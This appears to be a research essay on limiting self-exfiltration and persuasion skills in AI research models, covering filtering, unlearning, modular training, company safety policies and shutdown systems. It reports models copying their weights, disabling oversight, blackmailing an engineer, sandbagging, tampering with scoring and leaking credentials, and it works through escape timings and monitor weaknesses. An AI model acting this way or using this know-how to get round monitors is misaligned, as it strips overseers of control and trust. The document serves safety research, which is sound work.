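Opus 5 did lag behind Mythos 5 in completing attacks. In Anthropic's tests on open-source software, Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4% of targets and Mythos 5 on 80%, but Opus 5 produced only 4 complete attacks, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents this weakness as deliberate, but the comparison can't establish that, because the two models may differ in many other ways. Mythos Preview, which also had no specific training in hacking, wrote working Firefox attacks about 70% of the time.

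Leaving out hacking tasks also doesn't stop a model from practicing hacking on other tasks. If a company trains a model on 100,000 programming tasks, and 1% of them are broken so that the model can pass only by tampering with the scoring system, then 1,000 tasks reward tampering. OpenAI's broken training tasks also rewarded tampering. To prevent this, a developer has to repair such tasks and check how the model succeeded, which is slow and never catches everything.

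The equivalent precaution for persuasion is to avoid rewarding a model for changing people's minds. This should help a great deal, because such training made models much more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. But it would not stop a research model from learning to please the people who rate its proposals. A company could have another model rewrite each proposal in the same plain style before anyone rates it, so that eloquence doesn't raise the rating. The company could also wait to give the reward until an experiment has tested the proposal. Both measures would slow feedback, and a model trained this way might explain its ideas badly.

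Leike's preference for short tasks could limit escape skills too, because an escape takes many steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 10-step task about 90% of the time but a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. Training on long tasks might raise its reliability to 99.9% per step, which would let it complete the 500-step task about 61% of the time. Long experiments also take many steps, so a company that trains only on short tasks gives up much of the model's ability to run them alone.

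### Unlearning

Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer collects examples of what the model should lose (the "forget set") and what it should keep (the "retain set"). The developer then trains the model further so that it gets worse on the forget set but performs as well as before on the retain set.

Circuit breaking, one of the stronger methods, trains the model to keep the patterns of numbers inside it the same when it processes text from the retain set. On text from the forget set, training pushes those patterns away from their original form until the model can no longer use them. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering on ordinary tests. Unlike filtering, it also stopped the model from using dangerous information in a passage it had just been given. It takes much less compute than filtering because the developer doesn't have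 to train a new model.

The weakness of unlearning is that the knowledge comes back. O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo unlearning methods. The training doesn't have to concern the removed subject. When they trained their models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the models trained on filtered data still lacked the knowledge. This is likely because unlearning mostly suppresses a skill and leaves it in the weights.

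Training a model on harmless programming tasks might restore a hacking skill that earlier training had suppressed. This is a problem if a thief has the weights, but it also matters for a research model that never leaves the company, because developers keep training their models to improve them. The company would have to repeat its escape tests after every update.

Researchers have tried several ways to make unlearning last. In one, called adversarial training, a simulated attacker repeatedly tries to retrain the model, and the developer adjusts the weights until the attack fails. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that this takes a lot of computation and that the protection often fails against attacks that differ only slightly from the simulated one. O'Brien and colleagues left a well-known version of adversarial training out of their experiments because earlier studies had found that it garbled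 the model's writing and did not withstand retraining.

They also tried teaching models false biology, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge. This gave no convincing benefit over filtering, and often increased the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. Combining filtering with circuit breaking worked best overall, but none of their defenses held against someone who both retrained the model and gave it a passage containing the answer.

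Another approach is to train a new model to imitate an existing one, using only filtered text. The new model starts from random weights, so it has no suppressed skill for retraining to recover. O'Brien and colleagues describe an early demonstration of this, but its largest model had only 500 million weights and was tested with at most 500 steps of retraining.

### Confining a skill to a removable part

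A developer can also confine a dangerous skill to one part of the network during training and delete that part afterward. Training normally adjusts every weight using gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error. *Gradient Routing* (2024) proposes blocking some gradients depending on the text, so that a document about hacking, for example, changes only the weights in the chosen part.

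The developer has to decide which text to route to which part of the network. *Gradient Routing* compares this to designing a network's architecture, where people rely on intuition and then keep what works.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) develops the idea with a method named GRAM, which gives each sensitive subject its own module. The experiments used models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. After a module was removed, the model was about as hard to retrain on that subject as a model that had never been trained on the subject's text, and much harder to retrain than one that had gone through unlearning. The separation was also cleaner in larger models.

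Modules would suit an AI company because one training run could produce several versions of a model. The security team could use a version with the hacking module, and the agents doing alignment research could use one without it. The company would have to guard the module as carefully as the rest of the weights, since an agent that obtained both could recombine them.

No one has tested the method at full scale. A leading open model such as Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 560 times as many as the largest model in the GRAM experiments. A developer must also commit to the design before pretraining, so they can't apply it to an existing model.

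### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot has published the clearest figures for a commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed hacking data before making the weights public. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears that AI could make cyberattacks much worse.

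The removal cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model's predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a 57.5-point gain, or about 17%.

The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, which would matter to an attacker who gets one chance. But if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 81% of the time will succeed at least once in three tries more than 99% of the time. A company that wanted a research model unable to hack would get very little from a drop in success rate of this size.

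The case isn't a fair test of how well filtering can work. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model is built on the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Moonshot therefore probably removed the material from that later training, when the base model already had considerable hacking skill. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that American and British government testers found Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network. The best American models averaged 28.5.

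Moonshot had good reason to limit the skill itself. The same testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and anyone who downloads a public model can remove its refusals. But they can also try to train the missing skill back in, and Moonshot's announcement gives no measurement of how long that would take.

### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic tried something similar with Claude Opus 4.7, which it released in April 2026. Anthropic said in its announcement that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's hacking abilities, meaning to reduce them more than its other abilities. The announcement doesn't include the method or a score for a version of the model trained without these efforts, so outsiders can't calculate their effect.

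The nearest substitute is to compare Opus 4.7 with the models released before and after it. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, which summarizes Anthropic's tests, and the rest come from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.8. All the tests ran without blocks.

| Model | Reproduced known flaws (CyberGym) | Wrote a working Firefox attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74% | 0.8% |
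| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 8.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83% | 70.8% |

Hacking ability barely changed between Opus 4.6 and 4.7. On the Firefox test, successes rose from two to three in 250 attempts. Programming ability improved a great deal, with The Decoder reporting a rise from 53.4% to 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering. This is what one would expect if Anthropic's efforts had worked.

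However, Opus 4.7 got at least part of the way to a Firefox attack clearly more often than Opus 4.6. The rate for Opus 4.6 was about 23%, and Anthropic has published two figures for Opus 4.7, 45% at its release and 35% in the later report. The model may have been improving at hacking all along, even though its attacks didn't yet work. The efforts to limit this skill seem at most to have slowed its development, and Opus 4.8 was already better at it.

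### Why hacking and persuasion are harder to remove

Knowledge of pathogens is a good target for filtering because it consists largely of facts in documents with a distinctive vocabulary. A model can lose most of these facts and still write software or discuss philosophy. Much of the knowledge also came from laboratory experiments, so someone who wants it back can't recover it by reasoning alone.

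Hacking has no such boundary, because it draws mostly on ordinary programming skill. Siddiqui and colleagues warn that a model may rebuild a missing capability by combining harmless knowledge that the developer left in. This is easier for hacking because an agent can try an attack, see at once whether it worked, and try again, all without a laboratory.

Filtering out much of the text about programming and networks would ruin the model as a research engineer. Filtering more narrowly may not work either. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing studies that filtering can durably limit knowledge of whole scientific or engineering fields, but not of small specialties within them. They list as an open question whether it can limit offensive hacking skills, because these are closely tied to defending computers.

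Examples of persuasion are spread even more widely through training data. They appear in novels, advertisements, court records, scientific papers and family arguments, and no list of keywords would pick them out. A model also needs much of the same skill to explain a result to someone who doubts it. Even if a developer weakened the skill, it might return quickly, since training can make even a small model persuasive.

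Alignment research uses the skills behind both self-exfiltration and persuasion, for example to test a monitoring system or to convince colleagues that a safety plan has a serious flaw. A research model without these skills would be safer but useless for some of the work that companies most want done.

It is probably better to limit the parts of each skill that alignment research needs least. An alignment researcher often has to find flaws in code but rarely has to turn them into working attacks. Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them, which suggests that the two abilities are partly separable. A research model also has to argue from evidence, but it doesn't need to practice flattery or learn which employees are lonely or in debt.

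### Training text that changes behavior

Changing the training text can also affect what a model is inclined to do. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models behave badly partly because they learn from so many stories and articles about AI behaving badly. They trained models of the same size as those in *Deep Ignorance*, varying only the text about AI, and asked each model to choose between two actions in situations such as an impending shutdown.

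A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding invented documents about AI systems that behaved well, about 1% of the training text, lowered the rate to 9%. Removing most discussion of AI instead lowered it only to 31%. Adding documents about misaligned AI raised it to 51%.

The improvement also appeared on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, where the rate of misaligned actions fell from 40% to 6%. The harmful effect did not appear on these questions, where the rate stayed at 40%. The improvement also lasted through later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had learned from good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Average performance on general tests fell by at most 4 percentage points.

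These results concern propensity, so a model that picks the well-behaved answer may be just as able to break into a server, and a thief who retrained it could still use that ability. A model's written answers also may not predict what it does, as Mythos 5's attack on a GitHub project showed.

The study is still useful for deciding what to filter. Adding good examples improved behavior much more than removing text about AI did, so a company can keep the alignment literature that its research model needs and filter only text that teaches the model how to do something dangerous.

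### Capability control as a separate goal

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should treat limiting what a model can do as a separate goal from alignment. Most companies now pursue both in the same round of training. But whether an aligned model should answer a question depends on who is asking and why, which lets people deceive it. They define capability control as setting limits that hold in every context. They want developers to apply such limits to the training data, the weights and the system around the model, because each kind of limit fails in a different way.

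They suspect that the separation would also help explain why safety training makes models less useful. They guess that most of the loss comes from limiting capabilities and little from teaching a model to follow people's intentions. Nobody can easily test this conjecture while companies do both at once.

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that alignment depends too much on context to be the only protection. They are responding to the objection that a fully aligned model would not need limits on its abilities because it would never misuse them. A simpler reply for a research model is that no company can yet show that its model is fully aligned.

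Critics also object that knowledge in a large model is too interconnected for anyone to remove one dangerous capability without damaging the rest. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that perfect removal is difficult but think it is worth making a capability harder to recover, because most attackers have limited resources. This reply is stronger for self-exfiltration than for theft. A thief with the weights can retrain them for weeks, but a model trying to escape normally can't retrain itself first. Even a reduction that retraining could easily reverse could therefore hold while the model is inside the company, unless the model's research lets it start training runs on its own weights.

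The objection is stronger when it comes to lost programming ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its new hacking skill, and no published experiment has made a leading model poor at hacking while leaving it excellent at programming. Siddiqui and colleagues also count restrictions outside the model as capability control, so a company could follow their advice and still have a model whose weights contain every skill it needs to escape.

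They add that existing tests often can't distinguish a missing capability from a hidden one. How quickly a skill returns is a useful clue. Jang and colleagues restored a hidden programming skill in about 100 steps, whereas the filtered biology models withstood 10,000 steps of a different kind of training. A company could retrain an isolated copy of its research model on hacking tasks and record how many steps the skill takes to appear. If it appears within a few dozen steps, the company has only hidden the skill, not removed it.

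## Using research models that already have these abilities

Nobody has published a way to make a leading model poor at hacking while keeping it excellent at programming. AI companies therefore do alignment research with models that may be able to exfiltrate their own weights. In *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*, Leike set a harder standard for developers of such models, who have to show that the model would not try to exfiltrate itself. Developers can also strengthen their security until the model can't get past it, though the next model may be able to. Companies also monitor their models' work to catch any attempts that still occur.

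Showing that a model has good motives gets harder as its abilities grow. The expected number of escapes per year is the number of tasks a company's models do that year, times the share of tasks in which a model tries to escape, times the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose the models do 10 million tasks a year and the company will accept an average of one escape per century. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the company can tolerate an attempt in one task out of a million. If half of all attempts succeed, it can tolerate an attempt in only one task out of 500 million.

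Testers can't establish a rate that low by counting attempts. To be 95% confident of it, they would need about 1.5 billion realistic trials with no attempts, which is 150 years of this company's work. The company therefore needs either another reason to expect good behavior, such as an understanding of how training shaped the model's goals, or security strong enough to make success unlikely again.

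### How company rules changed

Several AI companies publish rules that set thresholds, or levels of ability at which the company promises to act, such as by guarding the weights more closely. Anthropic released the first version of its rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, when a model's ability to replicate itself still triggered stricter safeguards. Anthropic also aimed at "containment", which included preventing either a thief or the model itself from taking the weights.

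The October 2024 version, which reduced replication to a checkpoint for further testing, covered only security. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped replication from the thresholds altogether. Anthropic (2026) explained that rewrite in general terms, as a way to keep what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent. In its public log of policy versions, Anthropic explains many smaller edits but does not mention replication.

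The change is easy to defend because even public models can now replicate on poorly guarded machines, so replication tests are no longer good evidence of whether Anthropic's own model could get out of Anthropic. But a test of whether the model could reach its guarded weights would have been a better replacement than no threshold.

Meanwhile, Anthropic's rules came to depend more on arguments about models' motives. In March 2025, it set a separate threshold for models able to fully automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out took more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Version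 3.0 of the rules then introduced Risk Reports covering all of Anthropic's deployed models.

Under its Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, OpenAI tracks an ability only if the possible harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It judged that replication did not yet meet these criteria and moved it to a list of research categories. It also stopped tracking persuasion, which it said it would address through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The limits on campaigning do not protect an OpenAI engineer from persuasion by a research model.

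Regulation has partly brought persuasion back as a risk for developers to assess. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. The code lists harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks that developers should assess.

By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold in September 2025 for models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. It said the addition put its research on manipulation by AI into practice. The same revision addressed misaligned models that might stop their operators from redirecting them or shutting them down. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, when a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, bodies such as its AGI Safety Council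 must approve the response plan.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached opposite decisions on persuasion, but both were mainly thinking of harm to the public. Neither limited how persuasive a model may be if it works with staff who can access the weights.

OpenAI's threshold for hacking is closer to Leike's concern. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a model with a High level of a tracked ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches the Critical level must also have safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

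In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for hacking. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This result would probably disqualify a model from alignment research under Leike's proposal, but OpenAI's rules allow the company to keep using the model with stronger safeguards.

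### Experiments on attempts to leave

In 2024 Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, examined OpenAI's o1 before its release. According to Mowshowitz's *AIs Will Increasingly Attempt Shenanigans*, the testers gave the model a goal and told it that "nothing else matters". In the escape test, it then found information that its developers were about to replace it with a model that had different goals, and it had tools to copy what appeared to be its own weights. Willison's *OpenAI o1 system card* quotes the finding that o1 tried to copy the weights out and overwrite the new model in 2% of cases. In a related test, it tried in 5% of cases to turn off a system that was overseeing it.

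That 2% applies to one artificial situation. If a model encountered such a situation in one task out of a million and tried to exfiltrate itself 2% of the time, it would try once in 50 million tasks on average. Nobody has measured how often research models encounter similar situations in their work, so the 2% can't be used to estimate the risk at any company.

In the 2024 experiments by Greenblatt and others, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out much more often. When given an easy chance, it did so in 35% of trials at first, and in 63% after the researchers had used reinforcement learning to train it to comply with harmful requests. They saw high rates only when the model had reason to think that Anthropic was training it in ways it would find clearly unacceptable. The rise is still worrying, because training meant to make the model more obedient also made it more likely to try to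 copy its weights out.

A year later, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to escape in simulated emergencies, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*.

A common objection is that these tests are contrived. The testers threaten the model and leave it an obvious way out, much as Anthropic did in its blackmail study, *Agentic misalignment*. The model was trained on many stories and essays about AI systems that fight to survive, so it may simply be doing what the scenario seems to call for. On this view, its behavior reflects its training data more than its aims.

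Others reply that a model with real tools that plays an escaping AI takes the same actions as one that wants to escape, and the company loses its weights either way. This is a good answer to the view that role-play is harmless, but it doesn't settle how often a model would play the part outside a test.

Alignment research may be unusually likely to prompt a model to behave like an AI in a story. A research model may spend all day reading memos about misaligned models, designing shutdown tests and preparing the training of its successor, while a model that helps a hospital with its schedules seldom reads about AI systems facing replacement. If such material does have this effect, the objection gives a company more reason to worry about its research models than about its other products. Training text can also make this behavior less likely, since models in the alignment-pretraining study behaved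 better after training on text about well-behaved AI.

Observing models during real work avoids the problem of staging. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and improved the model's alignment before restoring limited access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports another case, in which an internal model that was trying to cheat at proving a theorem posted a researcher's GitHub access token where anyone could read it.

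The token incident resembles the Hugging Face attack, in which agents also did harm while pursuing a passing result. Neither case suggests that escape was a model's ultimate goal. A developer that checks only for that goal could therefore find no sign of it and still be in danger. The developer also has to show that the model will stop and report failure when it can't finish a task within the rules.

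### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

Anthropic's pilot report from 2025 on Claude Opus 4 combined arguments about ability and motive. For all nine of the sabotage pathways it considered, including self-exfiltration, the company relied on three general claims:

1. Opus 4 is unreliable at very complex tasks.
2. It can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks during complex tasks, even when someone tells it to.
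3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Only the third claim is about motive. The other two would have protected Anthropic even if the third had been wrong, but both weaken as models improve.

METR agreed that self-exfiltration by Opus 4 contributed little to the risk of catastrophe, and it mostly agreed with the claim about goals. It mainly objected that the model might reason toward misaligned ends by something like instinct, without writing the reasoning where testers could see it. METR therefore thought some of Anthropic's conclusions about the model's propensity might be overconfident, though it still considered such hidden reasoning unlikely to create a significant risk.

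METR also rejected Anthropic's argument that a misaligned model would gain little by hiding its general ability (sandbagging). Anthropic had reasoned that a model that looks unreliable gets used less and so has fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR replied that a misaligned model might prefer to wait for a better opportunity, or to mislead researchers about how fast models were improving.

Anthropic's sabotage reports have since grown into broader Risk Reports. The August 2026 report has a section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, which METR also reviewed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight because they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or blocked its publication. It made no redactions, and the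 reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions in response to its comments.

METR had better access when it reviewed another section, on automated research. It received extensive private data. Anthropic could still redact private information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request external reviews of Risk Reports, and it has the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. External review is most useful for claims about motive, because readers can't check those claims with a public benchmark.

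### Means, motive and opportunity

METR's Frontier Risk Report covered the agents working inside four companies between mid-February and mid-March 2026, including unreleased models. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning, along with information about how it used and monitored the models.

METR organized the evidence by asking whether agents had the means to start a rogue deployment, a motive, and an opportunity left open by the company's safeguards. It judged that they plausibly had a motive and an opportunity. They had the means for a small deployment but not for a highly robust one, so the reassurance again came mostly from limits on the agents' abilities.

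The report covers rogue deployments inside a company, so it doesn't establish how easily an agent could take its weights. It also depended on the cooperation of the companies, any of which could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its private information. METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It set a fairly high bar for disputing a company's redactions. A reader responded that METR needed its relationship with the companies more than they needed its evaluation.

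OpenAI has since begun to let assessors work inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will independently evaluate its models' alignment and its safeguards. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, and a procedure for resolving disputes. This access could help answer the question the Frontier Risk Report left open, if OpenAI lets the assessors examine how it stores its weights.

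### What OpenAI changed after its autumn pause

TechSpot reports that OpenAI paused training in September 2026 because an agent had contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI also stopped evaluations and any use of its most capable models with tools. A person had acknowledged an alert within 20 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and the agent ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model and planned a new run with better alignment training.

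Two and a half hours would be long enough to send a trillion-weight model over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection. The agent had only a limited connection and was trying to answer a research question, so OpenAI did not come close to losing its weights. But the delay shows that an alert is of little use when nobody can act on it quickly.

OpenAI has since built Control Room, a central system that manages research jobs. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into an experiment. If Control Room fails, research jobs that use the most advanced models also stop producing output.

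In 35 seconds, a connection of 1 gigabit per second can send about 4.4 gigabytes, less than half a percent of the trillion-weight file. However, stopping a model's output does not stop a copying program that the agent has already started, so the company also has to be able to cut the connection.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation because it thinks alignment methods are not yet good enough to prevent harm alone. 日本時事新聞 lists three reasons why OpenAI is especially strict at this stage. The models have not finished their safety training, they take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually, and researchers sometimes run them in larger groups than customers do.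 In one project, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

Once a model passes the review for staff use, it can reach the internet and OpenAI's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and relies more heavily on the model's alignment from then on. This access would make the model a much better research assistant than one that works in isolation, because it can find out what colleagues are doing, read the code it is supposed to improve, and talk to the people who run the systems. The same access would also help it escape, so Leike's question about motive matters most at this stage.

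OpenAI also wants developers to work toward safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptably low. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already have to make them. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings hard-to-predict behavior, which makes it difficult to be as rigorous about AI. For now, the safety documentation it recommends includes an account of how a company investigates misalignment incidents.

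Before the autumn pause, OpenAI had begun to require stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. When it moved its research to more secure environments that summer, it moved safety and alignment work first, so the research that Leike wanted to automate was delayed less. It also promised to extend the Preparedness Framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment.

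OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This could help, since people can't check the actions of thousands of agents as fast as the agents take them. But if the defending model has the same hidden flaw as the research model it guards against, both could fail together. OpenAI would have to test the defender at least as skeptically as it tests the research model.

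### Withholding the ability or accepting it

A company that withholds the ability to escape has a simpler argument for safety. If its research model can't reach the weights or persuade anyone to release them, the company will keep control whatever the model's goals are and whoever gives it orders. But the company must do without its most capable models, and its evidence depends on tests that a model may recognize or fail on purpose.

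A company that accepts these abilities in its research models can use its best model, including to find holes in the company's security, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked its sandboxes. An escape would require two failures, a model that tries to leave and security that doesn't stop it. These failures are unlikely to be independent, because a more capable model is both harder to contain and better at hiding its aims from testers. If the company put the chance of each at 5%, the chance of both would therefore probably be higher than the 0.25% for independent failures.

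Security must cover the staff as well as the computers. In October 2024, Anthropic planned to give employees only temporary access to the weights, require other people's approval for that access, and build research tools that don't need direct access. It also planned to plant fake weights to catch intruders. However, in May 2025, the month it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard for that model had to cover. An engineer working with a model that is an expert hacker might well count as a sophisticated insider.

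Neither policy has to apply to all of a company's research. The company could give its strongest model isolated tasks that need no internet access and can't affect the systems guarding the weights, and use an older, weaker model for work closer to those systems. The weaker model's tasks would take longer, but the strongest model could still do most of the hard thinking. Staff would also have to resist giving the stronger model more access each time it proved useful.

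No company has disclosed that one of its models exfiltrated its own weights, and a contributor to *But have the weights left the server* knew of no sign that this had happened at OpenAI. This gives some support for accepting the ability in research models, but the record covers only a few months of work with models as good at hacking as Astra.

A company that uses a research model with this ability should decide beforehand what would make it stop using the model. METR suggested something similar in 2025: that Anthropic state more clearly which evidence its conclusion depended on, so that readers would know which findings could overturn it. If a research model that can exfiltrate its own weights tries to do so even once, unprompted, during ordinary work, the company should suspend the model's use until it understands why.
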